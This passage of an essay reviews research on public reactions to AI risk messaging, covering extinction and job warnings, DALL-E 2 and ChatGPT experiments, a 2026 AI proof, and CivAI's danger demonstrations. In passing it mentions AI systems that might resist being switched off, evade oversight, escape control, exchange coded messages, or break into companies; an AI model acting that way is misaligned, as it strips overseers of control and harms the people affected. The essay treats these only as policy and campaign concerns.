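Another explanation is that people underestimate exponential growth. Suppose an AI system can do tasks that take a person one hour, and that this length doubles every six months. After five years it can do tasks that take a person 1,024 hours, or about half a year of full-time work. Someone who expects the length to grow by an hour every six months will predict 11 hours. Trippenbach and colleagues think this is why scenarios in which AI rapidly improves itself strike people as unrealistic.

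Telling people that experts expect powerful AI soon may not make them more worried. Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested this with 2,440 Americans in March 2024, in an experiment that UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) summarises. Some participants read that AI able to replace workers in many professions would arrive in 2026, others that it would arrive in 2030 or 2060, and a control group read no forecast. The earlier dates generally did not make people more concerned about losing jobs. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) adds that only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry, perhaps because it sounded more believable. This suggests that people can understand a short timeline without believing it. However, the experiment was about jobs and took place before AI agents were common, so people might believe an early date more readily now.

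The remaining explanation is that extinction has no connection with people's lives. Trippenbach and colleagues cite the self-reference effect, in which people remember information better when they relate it to themselves. People can remember a message without acting on it, but Ashkinaze and colleagues' experiments give the general idea some support, since writing a story set in one's own life made unfamiliar risks feel closer.

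Nuclear war looks like a counterexample, because the 1983 television film *The Day After* affected public opinion even though its viewers had never lived through a nuclear war. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that viewers knew about Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and that many had seen bombed cities themselves. That seems right, so the obstacle may be temporary. People had few real incidents to connect with AI catastrophe in 2025, and they have more now.

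Another, simpler explanation is that many people think extinction is unlikely or that other problems matter more. Those were the most common reasons Americans gave Rethink Priorities in 2023, and a person can hold either view without being in denial about death.

### Searches, and the year that followed

Trippenbach and colleagues also looked at Google searches between August 2021 and September 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked in late May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published its statement, and hardly changed around an international AI safety summit that November. Searches for "AI suicide" jumped in August 2025, after news coverage of the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California. Searches for "AI regulation", which had been close to zero, rose at about the same time.

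This is reasonable evidence that a child's death made people want to know more, but weaker evidence about which issues they consider important. People search for stories they have half heard, and someone alarmed by a warning about extinction might search for the speaker's name or a book title. Trippenbach and colleagues accept that search patterns are volatile and don't necessarily predict lasting public involvement.

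The data also end a year before the warnings of September 2026. When the paper came out, it could defensibly claim that there was no strong evidence of growing concern about existential risk. Since then, concern about AI ending humanity has risen considerably among American liberals, though not among conservatives. In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported growing worry after a week of warnings. These findings make it harder to argue that people turn away whenever someone mentions extinction.

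But AI agents had also broken into real companies that summer, and people were hearing about jobs and data centres, so the warnings may not have been the only cause. Blue Rose Research found AI gaining importance faster than any other issue in early 2026, months before the warnings in September, which therefore can't explain that part of the rise. People may also have become more worried about AI without ranking it much higher as an issue, in which case the original claim about salience could still be true.

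### Whether warnings about jobs do better

Many people are already receptive to a message about jobs. In a March 2026 poll in Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* (2026), 79% of Americans were concerned that the government had no plan to protect workers from losing jobs to AI. But people don't always answer such questions literally. In the same poll, 56% were concerned that they or a relative would lose a job to AI in the next year, while only 52% were concerned that this would happen for any reason. Losing a job for any reason can't be less likely than losing one to AI, so some people were probably expressing a dislike of AI.

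Battiston and colleagues had some respondents read a statement by an invented politician who predicted that AI and automation would destroy jobs and promised to protect workers. Compared with people who read nothing, these respondents were 6.7 percentage points more likely to want politicians to intervene, but no more willing to sign a petition. When the researchers surveyed 2,991 of the original respondents again about two months later, they found no remaining differences in policy views between the groups. All the groups had lived through the same events in the meantime, including a US presidential election.

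Another group read a balanced statement, which described the future as uncertain and mentioned both gains and losses. Their willingness to sign a petition was 3.5 points lower than that of people who had read nothing. An optimistic statement had a similar effect. Giving an even-handed account of AI and jobs may therefore leave people less inclined to act than saying nothing, which is a problem for campaigners who want to be fair.

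Taken together, Menon and Zhang's forecasts raised concern about technological unemployment. The argument for starting with jobs depends on people then ranking AI higher among the country's problems, but neither experiment appears to have measured this. Neither experiment compared job warnings with extinction warnings. The experiments show that job messages can change some answers for a while, much as extinction messages can.

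Children may be a better subject for a campaign than jobs, even though jobs scored higher. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people cared deeply about their work but rarely connected a threat to it with politics. They often thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. A parent has no similar way to deal alone with a chatbot that every other child at school is using.

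Messages about nearer harms can also fail. In its focus groups, Engagious found that "AI is making people dumber" did badly, because participants who used AI didn't think it was making *them* dumber. The claim that AI is dehumanising did much better, especially with liberals.

### Who is easiest to mobilise

Campaigners don't need to reach everybody, and Trippenbach and colleagues suggest where to begin. The Seismic Foundation's survey of June 2025 covered about 2,000 people each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents read 15 pairs of opposing statements and placed themselves somewhere between the two in each pair. The researchers combined answers that tended to go together, then used an algorithm to sort people with similar patterns into 20 groups. They recommend two of these in particular:

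- *Tech-Positive Urbanites*, about 20 million people across the five countries, are well educated, use AI a lot and protest more than most. They worry about AI mainly because of their own jobs. They are twice as likely as the average respondent to think AI could soon do almost everything they do at work.
- *World Guardians*, about 31 million people, are somewhat older and richer, socially progressive, and likely to vote and sign petitions. They feel fairly safe in their own jobs but worry about society and future generations. In this group, 60% think there is too little regulation of AI.

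Together the two groups make up roughly a tenth of the adults in those countries. They already worry about AI and take part in politics, so a campaign could get them to act without learning anything about how to interest Colin. That may be a sensible use of a small budget, since it is much easier to get a habitual signer to sign one more petition than to make someone else a habitual signer.

The two groups also seem to need different messages. Jobs are an obvious subject to raise with the Urbanites. The World Guardians are more troubled by issues such as AI making decisions in war, which worries 57% of them, and they might listen to a warning about catastrophe. The 18-message test can't confirm which messages suit which group, because it came four months after this survey and covered only Americans.

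Such groups also depend partly on the method used to find them. PsyPost's *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* describes a study by other researchers that used a similar technique on different questions and found four types of belief about AI. Twenty groups and four groups can both be useful summaries, but a campaigner shouldn't expect people classed as World Guardians, for example, to think of themselves that way.

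### From jobs to catastrophe

Trippenbach and colleagues think concern about nearer harms could lead to protection against catastrophe in two ways. Separate worries can merge into a single cause, as air quality, biodiversity and energy security came together as "the environment". And rules written for one harm can create institutions that are useful against another. To prevent more suicides, a government might require companies to test AI systems before release, submit to independent audits and protect whistleblowers. Inspectors who can demand a company's test results on self-harm could later demand its results on whether a model resists being switched off.

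They say this isn't automatic. Governments might settle for age limits on chatbots, and the public might then feel that somebody had dealt with the problem. Suppose Colin reads about a teenager's death and supports an age limit. Once the law passes, he is satisfied and has less reason to want independent audits than before.

The experiments on automation also give reasons for doubt. In 2019 Baobao Zhang, then at MIT, told Americans about the threat that automation posed to jobs, which changed their views of the threat. But according to Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019), three experiments produced no change in attitudes to trade and immigration, and no increase in support for retraining programmes. Berkman Klein Center's *No rage against machines* (2019) gives the same result. Five years later, after ChatGPT's release, Zhang and Menon found much the same in another experiment.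 People became more concerned about unemployment, but their support for retraining, a universal basic income and limits on automation did not change.

If fear of losing jobs doesn't even increase support for retraining, it is unlikely to increase support for measures against extinction. Other studies did find effects on policy views. Naked Capitalism's *Workers’ Responses to the Threat of Automation* (2023), a reposted column about another experiment, reports that fear of automation made workers want higher taxes and more redistribution. Battiston and colleagues describe an experiment by Anelli and colleagues in which workers watched videos of AI performing the main task of their own occupation. The videos affected support for AI regulation and a tax on automation, but not for ordinary redistribution. Showing people AI doing their own job may change their policy views even when a general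 forecast doesn't.

In Battiston and colleagues' experiment, all three statements slightly raised support for regulation, including the optimistic one, so the warning about job losses alone doesn't explain the increase. Just reading about AI and politics may have been enough.

A more basic complaint is that concern about jobs leads to rules about jobs. The New Republic reports around 70 to 80% agreement on measures such as retraining, benefits for workers who lose jobs to AI, and making AI companies pay for their energy and infrastructure. When Blue Rose Research asked what the government should do about AI job losses, 54% chose creating well-paid jobs and 17% chose giving people money. These may be good policies, but a country could adopt them all and still be unable to detect that an AI system had escaped its makers' control.

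The table shows how far some of the measures in these studies would help with that.

| Measure | Where it appears | Bearing on loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining and benefits | The New Republic | None |
| New jobs for displaced workers | Blue Rose Research | None |
| Age limits on chatbots | Trippenbach and colleagues | Almost none |
| Testing before release | Trippenbach and colleagues | Considerable, if the tests cover dangerous abilities |
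| Reporting of incidents | Engagious | Some, if companies must report attempts to evade oversight |
| A way to switch AI off in a crisis | Engagious | Direct, if it works on a system that resists |

(The last column is a judgement, not a finding from the studies.)

Support for Engagious's measures did not depend on fear of catastrophe. Conservatives distrusted "more regulation" in general but grudgingly accepted specific rules. Some liberals doubted that anyone would enforce the rules competently. These were focus groups, so they can't show how common such views are. But they suggest that a campaigner can begin with jobs and still ask for tests and shutdown mechanisms, though the campaigner then has to explain what a shutdown mechanism has to do with someone's job.

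### Whether extinction crowds out the present

People who care mainly about present harms have the opposite worry, that talk of extinction distracts from discrimination, misinformation and lost jobs. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks this charge into steps and questions each one. One version holds that talk of extinction creates hype and investment, which draw attention away from present harms. But ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the talk. Even if the talk did cause some of the investment, more investment wouldn't necessarily make people neglect present harms.

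Hoes and Gilardi tested whether extinction warnings reduce the public's concern about present harms. Their 2024 experiments included the extinction headlines described earlier, along with headlines about immediate harms and about AI's benefits. The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of how capable AI is of causing a catastrophe but did not consistently reduce their concern about present harms.

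Extinction headlines are unlikely to distract people much from AI's immediate harms, at least when people read five of them once. In the first experiment, the headlines raised ratings of AI's capability of causing immediate harm by 0.18 points on a five-point scale. In the second, they lowered ratings of how serious those harms would be by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. That drop is consistent with distraction, but it just missed statistical significance after an adjustment for the number of tests. The third experiment, with 4,800 people, found a difference of 0.11 points in the other direction, well within the range of chance.

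People also remained more worried about present harms. Even those who had just read about extinction thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harm than extinction, and more capable of it. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is odd because extinction would be far worse. Perhaps they didn't take the question literally, or found extinction too remote to rate its impact any higher.

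*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that these results concern individuals. They do not show whether warnings about extinction affect which problems governments regulate and which research gets funded. A survey respondent can worry about two problems at once, but ministers have limited time and foundations have limited money.

Judging by these results, mentioning extinction probably won't make people care less about jobs, which removes one argument against raising it first. A campaigner who starts with jobs would want to know whether reading about jobs makes people more or less worried about extinction. Hoes and Gilardi's article focuses on whether extinction distracts from present harms and doesn't settle this. Engagious tested only present harms first, so its success doesn't show that the reverse order would have failed.

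### Whether it is evasive

Suppose a campaigner believes that AI may kill everyone but hands out leaflets and a petition about call-centre jobs. A person who signs and later learns the campaigner's real reason may feel tricked and wonder what else the campaigner has left out. People who suspect that AI leaders talk about extinction as marketing would have more reason to be suspicious if they found that campaigners, too, were hiding what they really thought.

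Campaigners who worry mainly about extinction can reply that raising nearer harms first is not deceptive, because those harms are real. People are losing work and teenagers have died, and people can care about this without believing that AI could cause extinction. Similarly, politicians who support a bus lane because it cuts pollution are not deceiving shopkeepers when they say it will bring customers, as long as that is true. By this standard, a leaflet about jobs is honest if its claims are true and its author would want something done about jobs even if extinction were not a concern.

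Trippenbach and colleagues note that people judge how common something is by how easily they can recall an example, and that a story like Adam Raine's may therefore make such deaths seem more common than they are. They recommend such stories for drawing attention to AI, however common the harm may be. As with vivid stories about catastrophe, it would help to include a figure for how often the harm occurs, if one is available.

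Job warnings can be misleading, too. In one advertisement that Blue Rose Research gives as an example, the narrator says AI "is projected to eliminate 75% of our jobs" within five years. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), a critique by ITIF, a think tank that opposes what it calls anti-technology populism, says this figure has no credible basis. It also points out that Blue Rose Research was measuring whether such messages increased support for Democrats. They did so more than messages on other topics, but a message that wins votes for one party may put off the other party's supporters, whose support a law on AI safety might also need.

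Engagious's script largely avoids the charge of evasion, because it moves from present harms to catastrophe in front of the same audience. Listeners who accept the first part and reject the second still know what the speaker thinks. A leaflet about jobs could do something similar by adding a sentence that says the organisation behind it also worries about AI escaping human control. That sentence might reduce the number of signatures, but campaigners could measure the effect by printing it on half of the leaflets and comparing the two halves.

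## Image generators and chatbots as evidence of what AI can do

Campaigners can also start with a capability demonstration, which shows people what AI can do without showing any misuse or misbehaviour. In 2022 some wanted to use DALL-E 2, an image generator that OpenAI had opened to a limited number of testers that April. A tester typed a description, such as "a bulldog dressed as a wizard", and got about ten pictures within twenty seconds.

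That spring the Center for AI Safety ran a competition for short arguments about why AI safety matters. One entrant proposed that every such argument include pictures from DALL-E 2, because no other demonstration had such an immediate effect. The entrant thought people gave AI safety a low priority because dangerous AI sounded like science fiction, always a century away. Pictures can impress people who don't believe forecasts. Forecasts alone may not be enough to change people's priorities, since the early dates in Menon and Zhang's experiment generally didn't make people more worried about losing jobs.

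### What made the pictures convincing

Anyone can see whether a picture shows a bulldog dressed as a wizard, while most people can't judge a legal brief or a computer program. Most viewers also couldn't have made the picture themselves. In *Hello DALL-E!*, Kiai quotes Peter Harrison, a Cambridge music perception researcher, who thought this set DALL-E 2 apart from GPT-3, OpenAI's text generator at the time, because users could have written text like GPT-3's themselves but would have needed long training in drawing or painting to make DALL-E 2's pictures.

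Viewers could also choose the request. In *Playing with DALL·E 2*, an early tester invited readers to suggest descriptions and posted the results, which included two teddy bears doing research in a 1980s laboratory and red penguins playing poker. When strangers choose the requests, nobody can suspect the company of preparing the pictures in advance. But the tester warned that someone who posts an amazing picture may have looked at dozens first. Platformer's *How DALL-E could power a creative revolution* reported that the number of people with access was in the low thousands a couple of months after the launch, so most people saw only pictures that somebody else had picked.

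DALL-E 2 could draw penguins playing poker even though nobody had programmed it to. It had learned how words relate to images from a huge collection of examples from the internet, and it could combine ideas that probably hadn't appeared together in those examples. Pictures like these are good evidence against the belief that a machine can do only what somebody programs it to do, which some Americans gave as a reason for dismissing AI risk in a 2023 Rethink Priorities survey.

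DALL-E 2 also made obvious mistakes. It wrote gibberish when a picture needed words, and it drew hands and playing cards badly. Kiai found that it could draw an owl riding a Harley but not a mouse riding a goldfinch. One of the early tester's readers thought such mistakes were useful because they showed how far the system's common sense was from a human's and how risky it would be to rely on it. But a viewer could just as easily conclude that a system that makes such mistakes is harmless.

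The entrant also suggested asking an image generator for subjects such as "AI living with humans", in the hope of getting a picture of AI ruling over people. Such a picture would have been misleading, because image generators learn from pictures people have made, including plenty of science fiction. It would be evidence of what illustrators like to draw, not of what an AI system would do. The entrant thought the idea deserved only a side note, because such pictures would be hard to get without steering the system towards them.

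The competition produced little evidence about what persuades people. According to the rules in *$20k in prizes AI safety arguments competition*, entries could be paragraphs or single lines of up to 25 words, and the organisers planned to test them on policymakers, technology executives and AI researchers, not on members of the public like Colin. The competition received more than 800 entries, and 29 volunteers helped choose roughly the best tenth. In the comments on the Center for AI Safety's *$20k in bounties for AI safety public materials*, a reader asked for a ranking, and the organisers replied that they didn't have enough data to make an accurate one.

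One commenter complained that the competition paid for convincing arguments instead of true ones, and only for arguments on one side. The rules said that entries must not be misleading and that the judges would consider soundness as well as effectiveness, but nobody could win a prize by explaining why AI might be safe.

The Center for AI Safety thought that progress in AI was making people more willing to discuss the risk. It quoted Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, who recalled that ten or twelve years earlier researchers would roll their eyes at the idea of human-level AI, and said that fewer did so each year. Legg was giving his impression of researchers, who understood what the new systems had achieved and had reason to think about where the field was going. Someone who sees a funny AI-generated picture of a dog may not think about that.

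### From a bird to a catastrophe

A person who goes from seeing an AI-generated picture to worrying about extinction has to accept several claims, and an example from Kiai helps show which of them a picture supports. In 2016, researchers used one of the best image generators of the day to draw a mostly black bird with a red crest and a white patch on its cheek. Kiai later gave DALL-E 2 the same description and got far better pictures. DALL-E 2 also added details nobody had asked for, such as shadows, grass and branches. It showed birds in trees from below, and birds on the ground from the same level or from above.

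Suppose somebody shows Colin both sets of birds. The table sets out what he would have to accept, how much the pictures help, and what he might say if he stopped there. (The replies are invented.)

| Claim | What the pictures contribute | A reply from someone who stops here |
|---|---|---|
| This works | Nearly all the evidence he needs, if nobody has hidden the failures | "It still can't draw hands." |
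| It was impossible recently | A lot, but only because the 2016 birds are there for comparison | "Couldn't computers always do that?" |
| Progress will continue | A little, since two sets of pictures show a change but not how long it will last | "It can draw a bird now, so what is left to improve?" |
| The result could be very powerful | Almost nothing | "Drawing birds isn't running the country." |
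| Powerful systems could be dangerous | Nothing, and perhaps some evidence against it | "It did exactly what I asked." |

The pictures are most useful as evidence for the claims that people were least likely to dispute. Colin's estimate depends more on the later claims. Suppose he thinks there is a 50% chance that AI will keep improving quickly, a 50% chance that this would produce systems powerful enough to threaten humanity, and a 40% chance that such systems would then cause a catastrophe. Multiplying these gives 10%, the figure he tells pollsters. If the bird pictures raise the first number to 60% and the others stay the same, his estimate should rise to only 12%. If he also enjoys playing with the generator so much that he lowers the last number to 30%, his estimate should fall to 9%, even though he is now more impressed by AI.

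People can also expect rapid progress in AI and still think its dangers are far off. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025) describes a survey in which Swedes expected AI to bring medical breakthroughs within six to ten years, while many thought that human-level AI and uncontrollable superintelligent AI were more than twenty years away. Some of them may have meant that such systems would never exist. Either way, seeing image generators improve wouldn't obviously make them expect these systems sooner.

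People find it difficult to go from "it can draw" to "it could be very powerful" because they have to generalise from one ability to others. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024) studies how people do this with chatbots, using 19,000 examples. Its premise is that people who see a model answer one question revise their beliefs about how it would answer similar questions, but may not revise them at all about unrelated ones. A person who sees a good picture of a bird will therefore expect a good picture of a cat, but may not think it shows anything about whether AI could break into a computer network.

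Caution about what one impressive demonstration shows can be sensible. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) warned that researchers gave tests names like "reading comprehension" when the tests measured only a narrow version of that ability, and that this misled both the public and the researchers. Much of its account of AI's limits is now out of date, but it was right that success at one task doesn't by itself show general ability. A campaigner who wants to argue that AI has general ability needs examples from several kinds of task.

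No survey appears to have measured how many viewers stop at each claim, but Platformer's article records one viewer's thoughts in detail. During a first week with DALL-E 2, its author kept swearing and laughing at how good the results were, and compared it to seeing a YouTube video in a web page for the first time. The author also worried that illustrators could lose their jobs, that people could make pornographic fakes of their former partners, and that nobody would know which pictures were real. Loss of control over AI isn't among these worries, although the author clearly accepted that the technology would improve. They all concern pictures and what people might do with them, which is what one would expect if people generalise mainly to similar cases.

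A researcher could learn more by showing one group the 2016 and 2022 bird images, a second group only the 2022 images, and a control group ordinary photographs of birds. The researcher would then ask everyone about each of the five claims separately. If the images raised belief in further progress but not in danger, campaigners would know they also had to explain why that progress could be dangerous.

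### People who used ChatGPT became less worried

Trying AI reduced some people's concern. *Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) reports a July 2023 experiment on 1,041 working-age adults in the United Kingdom who already had ChatGPT accounts. The researchers encouraged 504 of them, chosen at random, to use ChatGPT for three tasks and told the other 537 not to use it. Both groups improved a rude and badly spelled email about a dispute at work, assessed how persuasive two texts about a universal basic income were, and answered questions on a difficult passage from a practice test for law school applicants. The best tenth of each group received a bonus.

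After the tasks, ChatGPT's users were more positive about AI in general, and their fears about their jobs had hardly changed. The researchers had expected the tasks to make them more negative about AI and more afraid for their jobs.

| Statement | Worked without ChatGPT | Encouraged to use ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| AI poses a serious threat to humanity | 48.8% agreed | 38.6% agreed |
| The government should limit some forms of AI | 66.6% agreed | 58.3% agreed |
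| People like me are likely to benefit from AI | 61.7% agreed | 70.5% agreed |
| AI products and services have more benefits than drawbacks | 48.9% agreed | 56.4% agreed |
| AI or other technology will replace my job within five years | 19.1% thought it likely | 16.4% thought it likely |

A gap as large as the one on the threat to humanity would arise by chance only about once in a thousand experiments. The data are consistent with a true gap of anywhere from about 4 to 16 points. The small difference on jobs could easily be due to chance.

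Random assignment makes this better evidence than surveys comparing AI users with non-users, because people who dislike AI tend to avoid it. The participants saw AI do office work competently and became less worried for humanity, which is evidence against the hope that people will worry more once they see what AI can do.

One possible reason is that the great majority of users found ChatGPT useful or very useful. Apparently, 37 of them had it answer the last question, which asked for their views in their own words. Someone who has just saved time by using AI may feel warmly towards it and answer every general question about it more favourably. That would explain why all four general attitudes moved in AI's favour. It would also mean that the fall from 48.8% to 38.6% could have happened without anyone reconsidering how likely a catastrophe was.

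Familiarity may also have mattered, because it is harder to imagine a machine as all-powerful after struggling to get it to do a simple task. When asked what was most important in dealing with AI's effects on the labour market, people who had used ChatGPT wrote slightly more about the technology's limits and slightly less about job losses than people who hadn't. The share of the answers devoted to each theme differed by only about 1.5 percentage points, so familiarity can't explain much.

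The tasks also gave people repeated experience of telling ChatGPT what to do and getting something close to what they wanted. They could reasonably take that as a sign that AI is controllable, although it is weak evidence about future systems that could resist being switched off. DALL-E 2 has the same drawback as a way of raising concern. Letting viewers choose the request helps convince them that the ability is real, but it also shows them a system doing what they ask.

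Everyone in the experiment already had a ChatGPT account, so few could have been surprised that such a tool existed. Haslberger and colleagues argue that this makes their estimates conservative because complete beginners would have reacted more strongly, but that follows only if beginners react in the same direction. A person who had never seen a machine write a decent letter might find it exciting or alarming. The results were much the same without the frequent users, but even the occasional users had tried ChatGPT before.

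The sample wasn't typical of the country either. When YouGov surveyed about 34,000 people in spring 2023, only around one in six had an account. Two-thirds of the experiment's participants were men, and almost four-fifths had degrees. Telling the control group to avoid ChatGPT may also have affected the result by suggesting that there was something wrong with using it. The researchers also asked their questions immediately after the tasks, when users' satisfaction was fresh.

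In the experiment, using ChatGPT for half an hour made people less supportive of restricting AI but more supportive of state-funded training for workers, so it did not make them more hostile to government in general. The researchers interpret the increased support for training as concern for other people whose jobs might be at risk.

The age of the tool is a more serious limit. In July 2023 ChatGPT returned text when asked, and few workplaces had adopted it. The University of St.Gallen's *Does AI change what people expect from government?* (2025) notes that the findings reflect that stage and that people may feel more at risk as AI grows more powerful and companies use it more widely. An agent that works alone for hours makes its user feel less in charge. *How Do People Reason about Social Protection in the Age of AI?* describes a larger study that Haslberger has since designed, with 3,000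 people each in the United States and Germany. It compares videos of expert predictions with videos that simulate working alongside AI or competing against it. That would show whether the role AI plays makes a difference, but the study is about welfare policies, not catastrophe.

### Newer experiments, and whether the surprise fades

No published experiment appears to have measured whether seeing the output of an image or video generator makes people think an AI catastrophe is more likely. The idea that DALL-E 2 would make people take existential risk seriously has therefore gone untested since 2022.

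The closest test concerns false information. *Between AI fear and digital agency* (Barisione, Rama and Marolla, 2025) surveyed 1,800 people about the danger that AI will blur the line between real and artificial content and so undermine democracy. Seeing political content made by AI made people more sensitive to such risks, especially those who knew little about AI. The reverse happened with ChatGPT in Britain, but the two results are compatible, because people in the British study used AI for their own work, while people in this one saw how others could use it on voters. People who knew little about AI already tended to fear it more, so the result doesn't show that such content would worry the unconcerned.

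But people had to infer very little to see the harm in the political content. Someone who sees an AI-made political advertisement can immediately think of a voter falling for it, while a bird with a red crest doesn't suggest a victim in the same way. Neither result would show whether people had started to worry about machines escaping human control.

Campaigners might also use an image generator to illustrate the catastrophe itself, as climate groups have done with floods and fires, but this can go wrong. *Realistic AI-generated climate disaster images decrease support for climate action* (Bünzli and Eppler, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,580 people. Some read a call for climate action, and others saw the same text with an AI-generated picture of a disaster. Realistic pictures made people more afraid, sad and guilty, which was associated with more willingness to make sacrifices for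 the climate. But they also made people feel pushed around, which was associated with less willingness. The two reactions roughly cancelled out, and in the first two experiments the realistic pictures had no reliable advantage over the text alone.

In the third experiment, people who saw a realistic picture and suspected, without being told, that AI had made it became less willing to make sacrifices. The researchers randomly assigned the pictures but not the suspicion, so people who already distrusted the message may have been quicker to suspect a fake. People also thought less of the sender when the picture was labelled as AI-made, so labelling didn't solve the problem of trust.

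Learning that a machine made a picture of a flood distracts viewers from the flood, but a campaigner demonstrating an image generator wants them to think about the machine. These experiments are therefore better evidence of the risks of illustrating a leaflet with an AI-made picture of a ruined city than of how Colin would react to seeing what DALL-E 2 could do. He might still not like the pictures. *Understanding how personality traits, experiences, and attitudes shape negative bias* found that the more strongly people believed AI had made an artwork, the less they liked it, though people who were very positive about technology tended to differ. Someone who dislikes a picture can still be impressed that a machine made it, but may not look at it for long.

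The other worry is that amazement wears off. In DALL-E 2's first months, Harrison suggested to Kiai that people might become less impressed by imitations of an artist's style and care more about things that only humans could still do. Harrison compared this to the Cottingley Fairies, staged photographs that fooled many people in the early days of photography but would fool far fewer later. Kiai said that being astonished by AI was already unfashionable in some circles.

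Pictures may also become less convincing as evidence of AI progress because, once they look like photographs, no further improvement is visible. The difference between the 2016 birds and the 2022 birds was obvious. But an AI company could make its systems ten times better at planning and persuading while its pictures of birds stayed the same, and someone who judged progress by the pictures would conclude that it had stopped.

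There is some evidence that people worry less about AI as they get used to it, but most of it compares different people at one time. Barisione and colleagues found that people who used social media more and were more comfortable with technology saw less risk in AI. They suggest that experienced users may be overconfident and inexperienced ones too afraid. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of earlier research, reports that attitudes to ChatGPT and image generators were generally neutral to positive, especially among people who used them casually or creatively. In both cases, people who were already relaxed about AI may have been more likely to start using it.

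Knowing about AI and using it may also have different effects. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) describes an earlier study in which people who knew more about ChatGPT saw greater risks in it, while people who had used it tended to see its benefits. If that holds more widely, campaigners who explain how an AI tool works could lead people to see more risk in it, while those who let people try the tool could lead them to see its benefits.

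Familiarity doesn't always calm people, either. The Phoenix Center, an American think tank, compared workers who used AI heavily with those who used it lightly, and concluded that familiarity "does not breed comfort". Its study, which was about job losses, suggests that workers who know AI well take the threat to their own jobs more seriously. In national polls, too, far more Americans used AI in 2026 than in 2021, yet a larger share were more concerned than excited about it. Wider use hasn't been enough to make the public relaxed, but the polls don't contradict the British experiment, because news about jobs, data centres and break-ins could have outweighed any calming effect of use.

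To measure habituation properly, researchers would have to show the same people new demonstrations over several months and record both their surprise and their risk estimates each time, because one might fall without the other. Colin could stop being amazed by AI pictures within a week and still remember years later that he had been wrong about what computers could do.

### Proofs that nobody can judge at a glance

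Several of AI's most impressive achievements of 2026 were in mathematics, a very different kind of demonstration. In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven Millennium Prize Problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million each. The task was to determine whether the equations engineers use to describe fluid flow can break down. About 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem for 88 hours.

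Few people can check this proof by reading it, whereas anyone can check a picture of a bulldog in a wizard's hat. According to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), the proof is 166 pages long and difficult even for mathematicians to follow. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said it was "not written for humans". Mathematicians accept it as correct largely because a computer has checked it, so someone like Colin has to trust both the mathematicians and the computer.

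A layperson reading the coverage could also miss the achievement. NPR's headline says that humanity has learned nothing so far, and much of the article is about a dispute over credit between OpenAI and a mathematician who had been working on the problem with a colleague at a rival company. A hurried reader might remember an unreadable paper and a quarrel, and miss the later explanation that mathematicians had been trying to solve the problem for years and thought they were getting close.

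The Navier–Stokes proof is much better evidence than a picture that AI could become very powerful. A competent illustrator could have painted Kiai's bird, so DALL-E 2 showed only that a machine could do quickly what some people already did well. No mathematician had published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, and someone who knows this, even if they know nothing about fluids, has reason to think that AI can exceed the best human experts at something difficult.

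It is hard to tell whether many laypeople have drawn that conclusion. The September polls on AI and human survival came after the proof, but also after public warnings from people inside AI companies, so they can't show what the proof contributed. Researchers could easily test the proof's effect by giving people a short, accurate account of it, a set of AI-made pictures, or neither, and then asking how capable and how dangerous they expected AI to become.

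A campaigner could also look for a task that is harder than drawing but still easy for the viewer to judge. Colin, who knows a great deal about running a garden centre, could ask an AI agent to plan next spring's orders from three years of sales figures and the long-range weather forecast. He would see within minutes whether the plan was good. It would probably impress him more than a proof, and he would probably learn more about AI's general abilities from it than from a picture. But he might be so pleased with the plan that he came away thinking AI was less of a threat, like the people who used ChatGPT in 2023.

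## Staged demonstrations of danger and real incidents

A danger demonstration shows people an AI system doing harm, either because somebody is misusing it or because it acts against its makers' wishes. CivAI, an American non-profit that software engineers Lucas Hansen and Siddharth Hiregowdara started in 2023, specialises in live demonstrations of what AI can do, many of them about danger. By its own count, it has given more than 100 briefings to government bodies and civil society groups.

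### What CivAI shows legislators and the public

In May 2025 CivAI presented its work to legislative staff in Sacramento, California. According to Pluribus News' *AI safety nonprofit demos dangers for lawmakers*, the audience saw scam emails, compromising fake images and invented news stories about real people. CivAI had made them with publicly available AI tools and personal details from the web, such as LinkedIn profiles. State assembly member Josh Lowenthal had agreed to let CivAI imitate his face and voice. CivAI also showed fake news stories and tweets about polling stations closing on election day because of threats.

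CivAI adapts the material to its audience. Its *Press* page quotes coverage in Massachusetts of one of its fake headlines, about a state aide losing their job for leaking sensitive data to China. Anyone can use the milder demonstrations on CivAI's website to make a deepfake of themselves in a few seconds, see a scam email written for a celebrity, or watch AI systems exchange coded messages. According to CivAI's *Demos of AI-Powered Cybersecurity Threats*, it shows its cyberattack demonstrations only to approved organisations, to prevent misuse.

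The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, also held an exhibition for Congress on Capitol Hill in February 2025 (Center for AI Policy, *CAIP Showcases Advanced AI Risks to Congress*, 2025). A team from MAIA, an AI alignment group at MIT, demonstrated phone scams that use artificial voices and public information about the victim.

The recorded reactions are enthusiastic. Lowenthal told Pluribus News that the presentation was "a wake-up call for policymakers". Michael Moore, who runs information security for Arizona's secretary of state, gave CivAI's demonstration to election officials from all 15 counties and said many more people now told him they really understood it. A reporter who had written about deepfakes said in the Hermiston Herald's *Cybersecurity group put me through shocking cyberattack demo* that experiencing one was entirely different. Hansen said there was "almost always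 a pretty strong emotional impact".

But Hansen runs the demonstrations, Moore gives them, and Lowenthal, a technology entrepreneur on the assembly's privacy committee, had volunteered to take part. Nobody appears to have published a survey of CivAI's viewers before and after a demonstration, with or without a control group. People who say "I really get it now" are also reporting their own change of mind, and such reports are often inaccurate.

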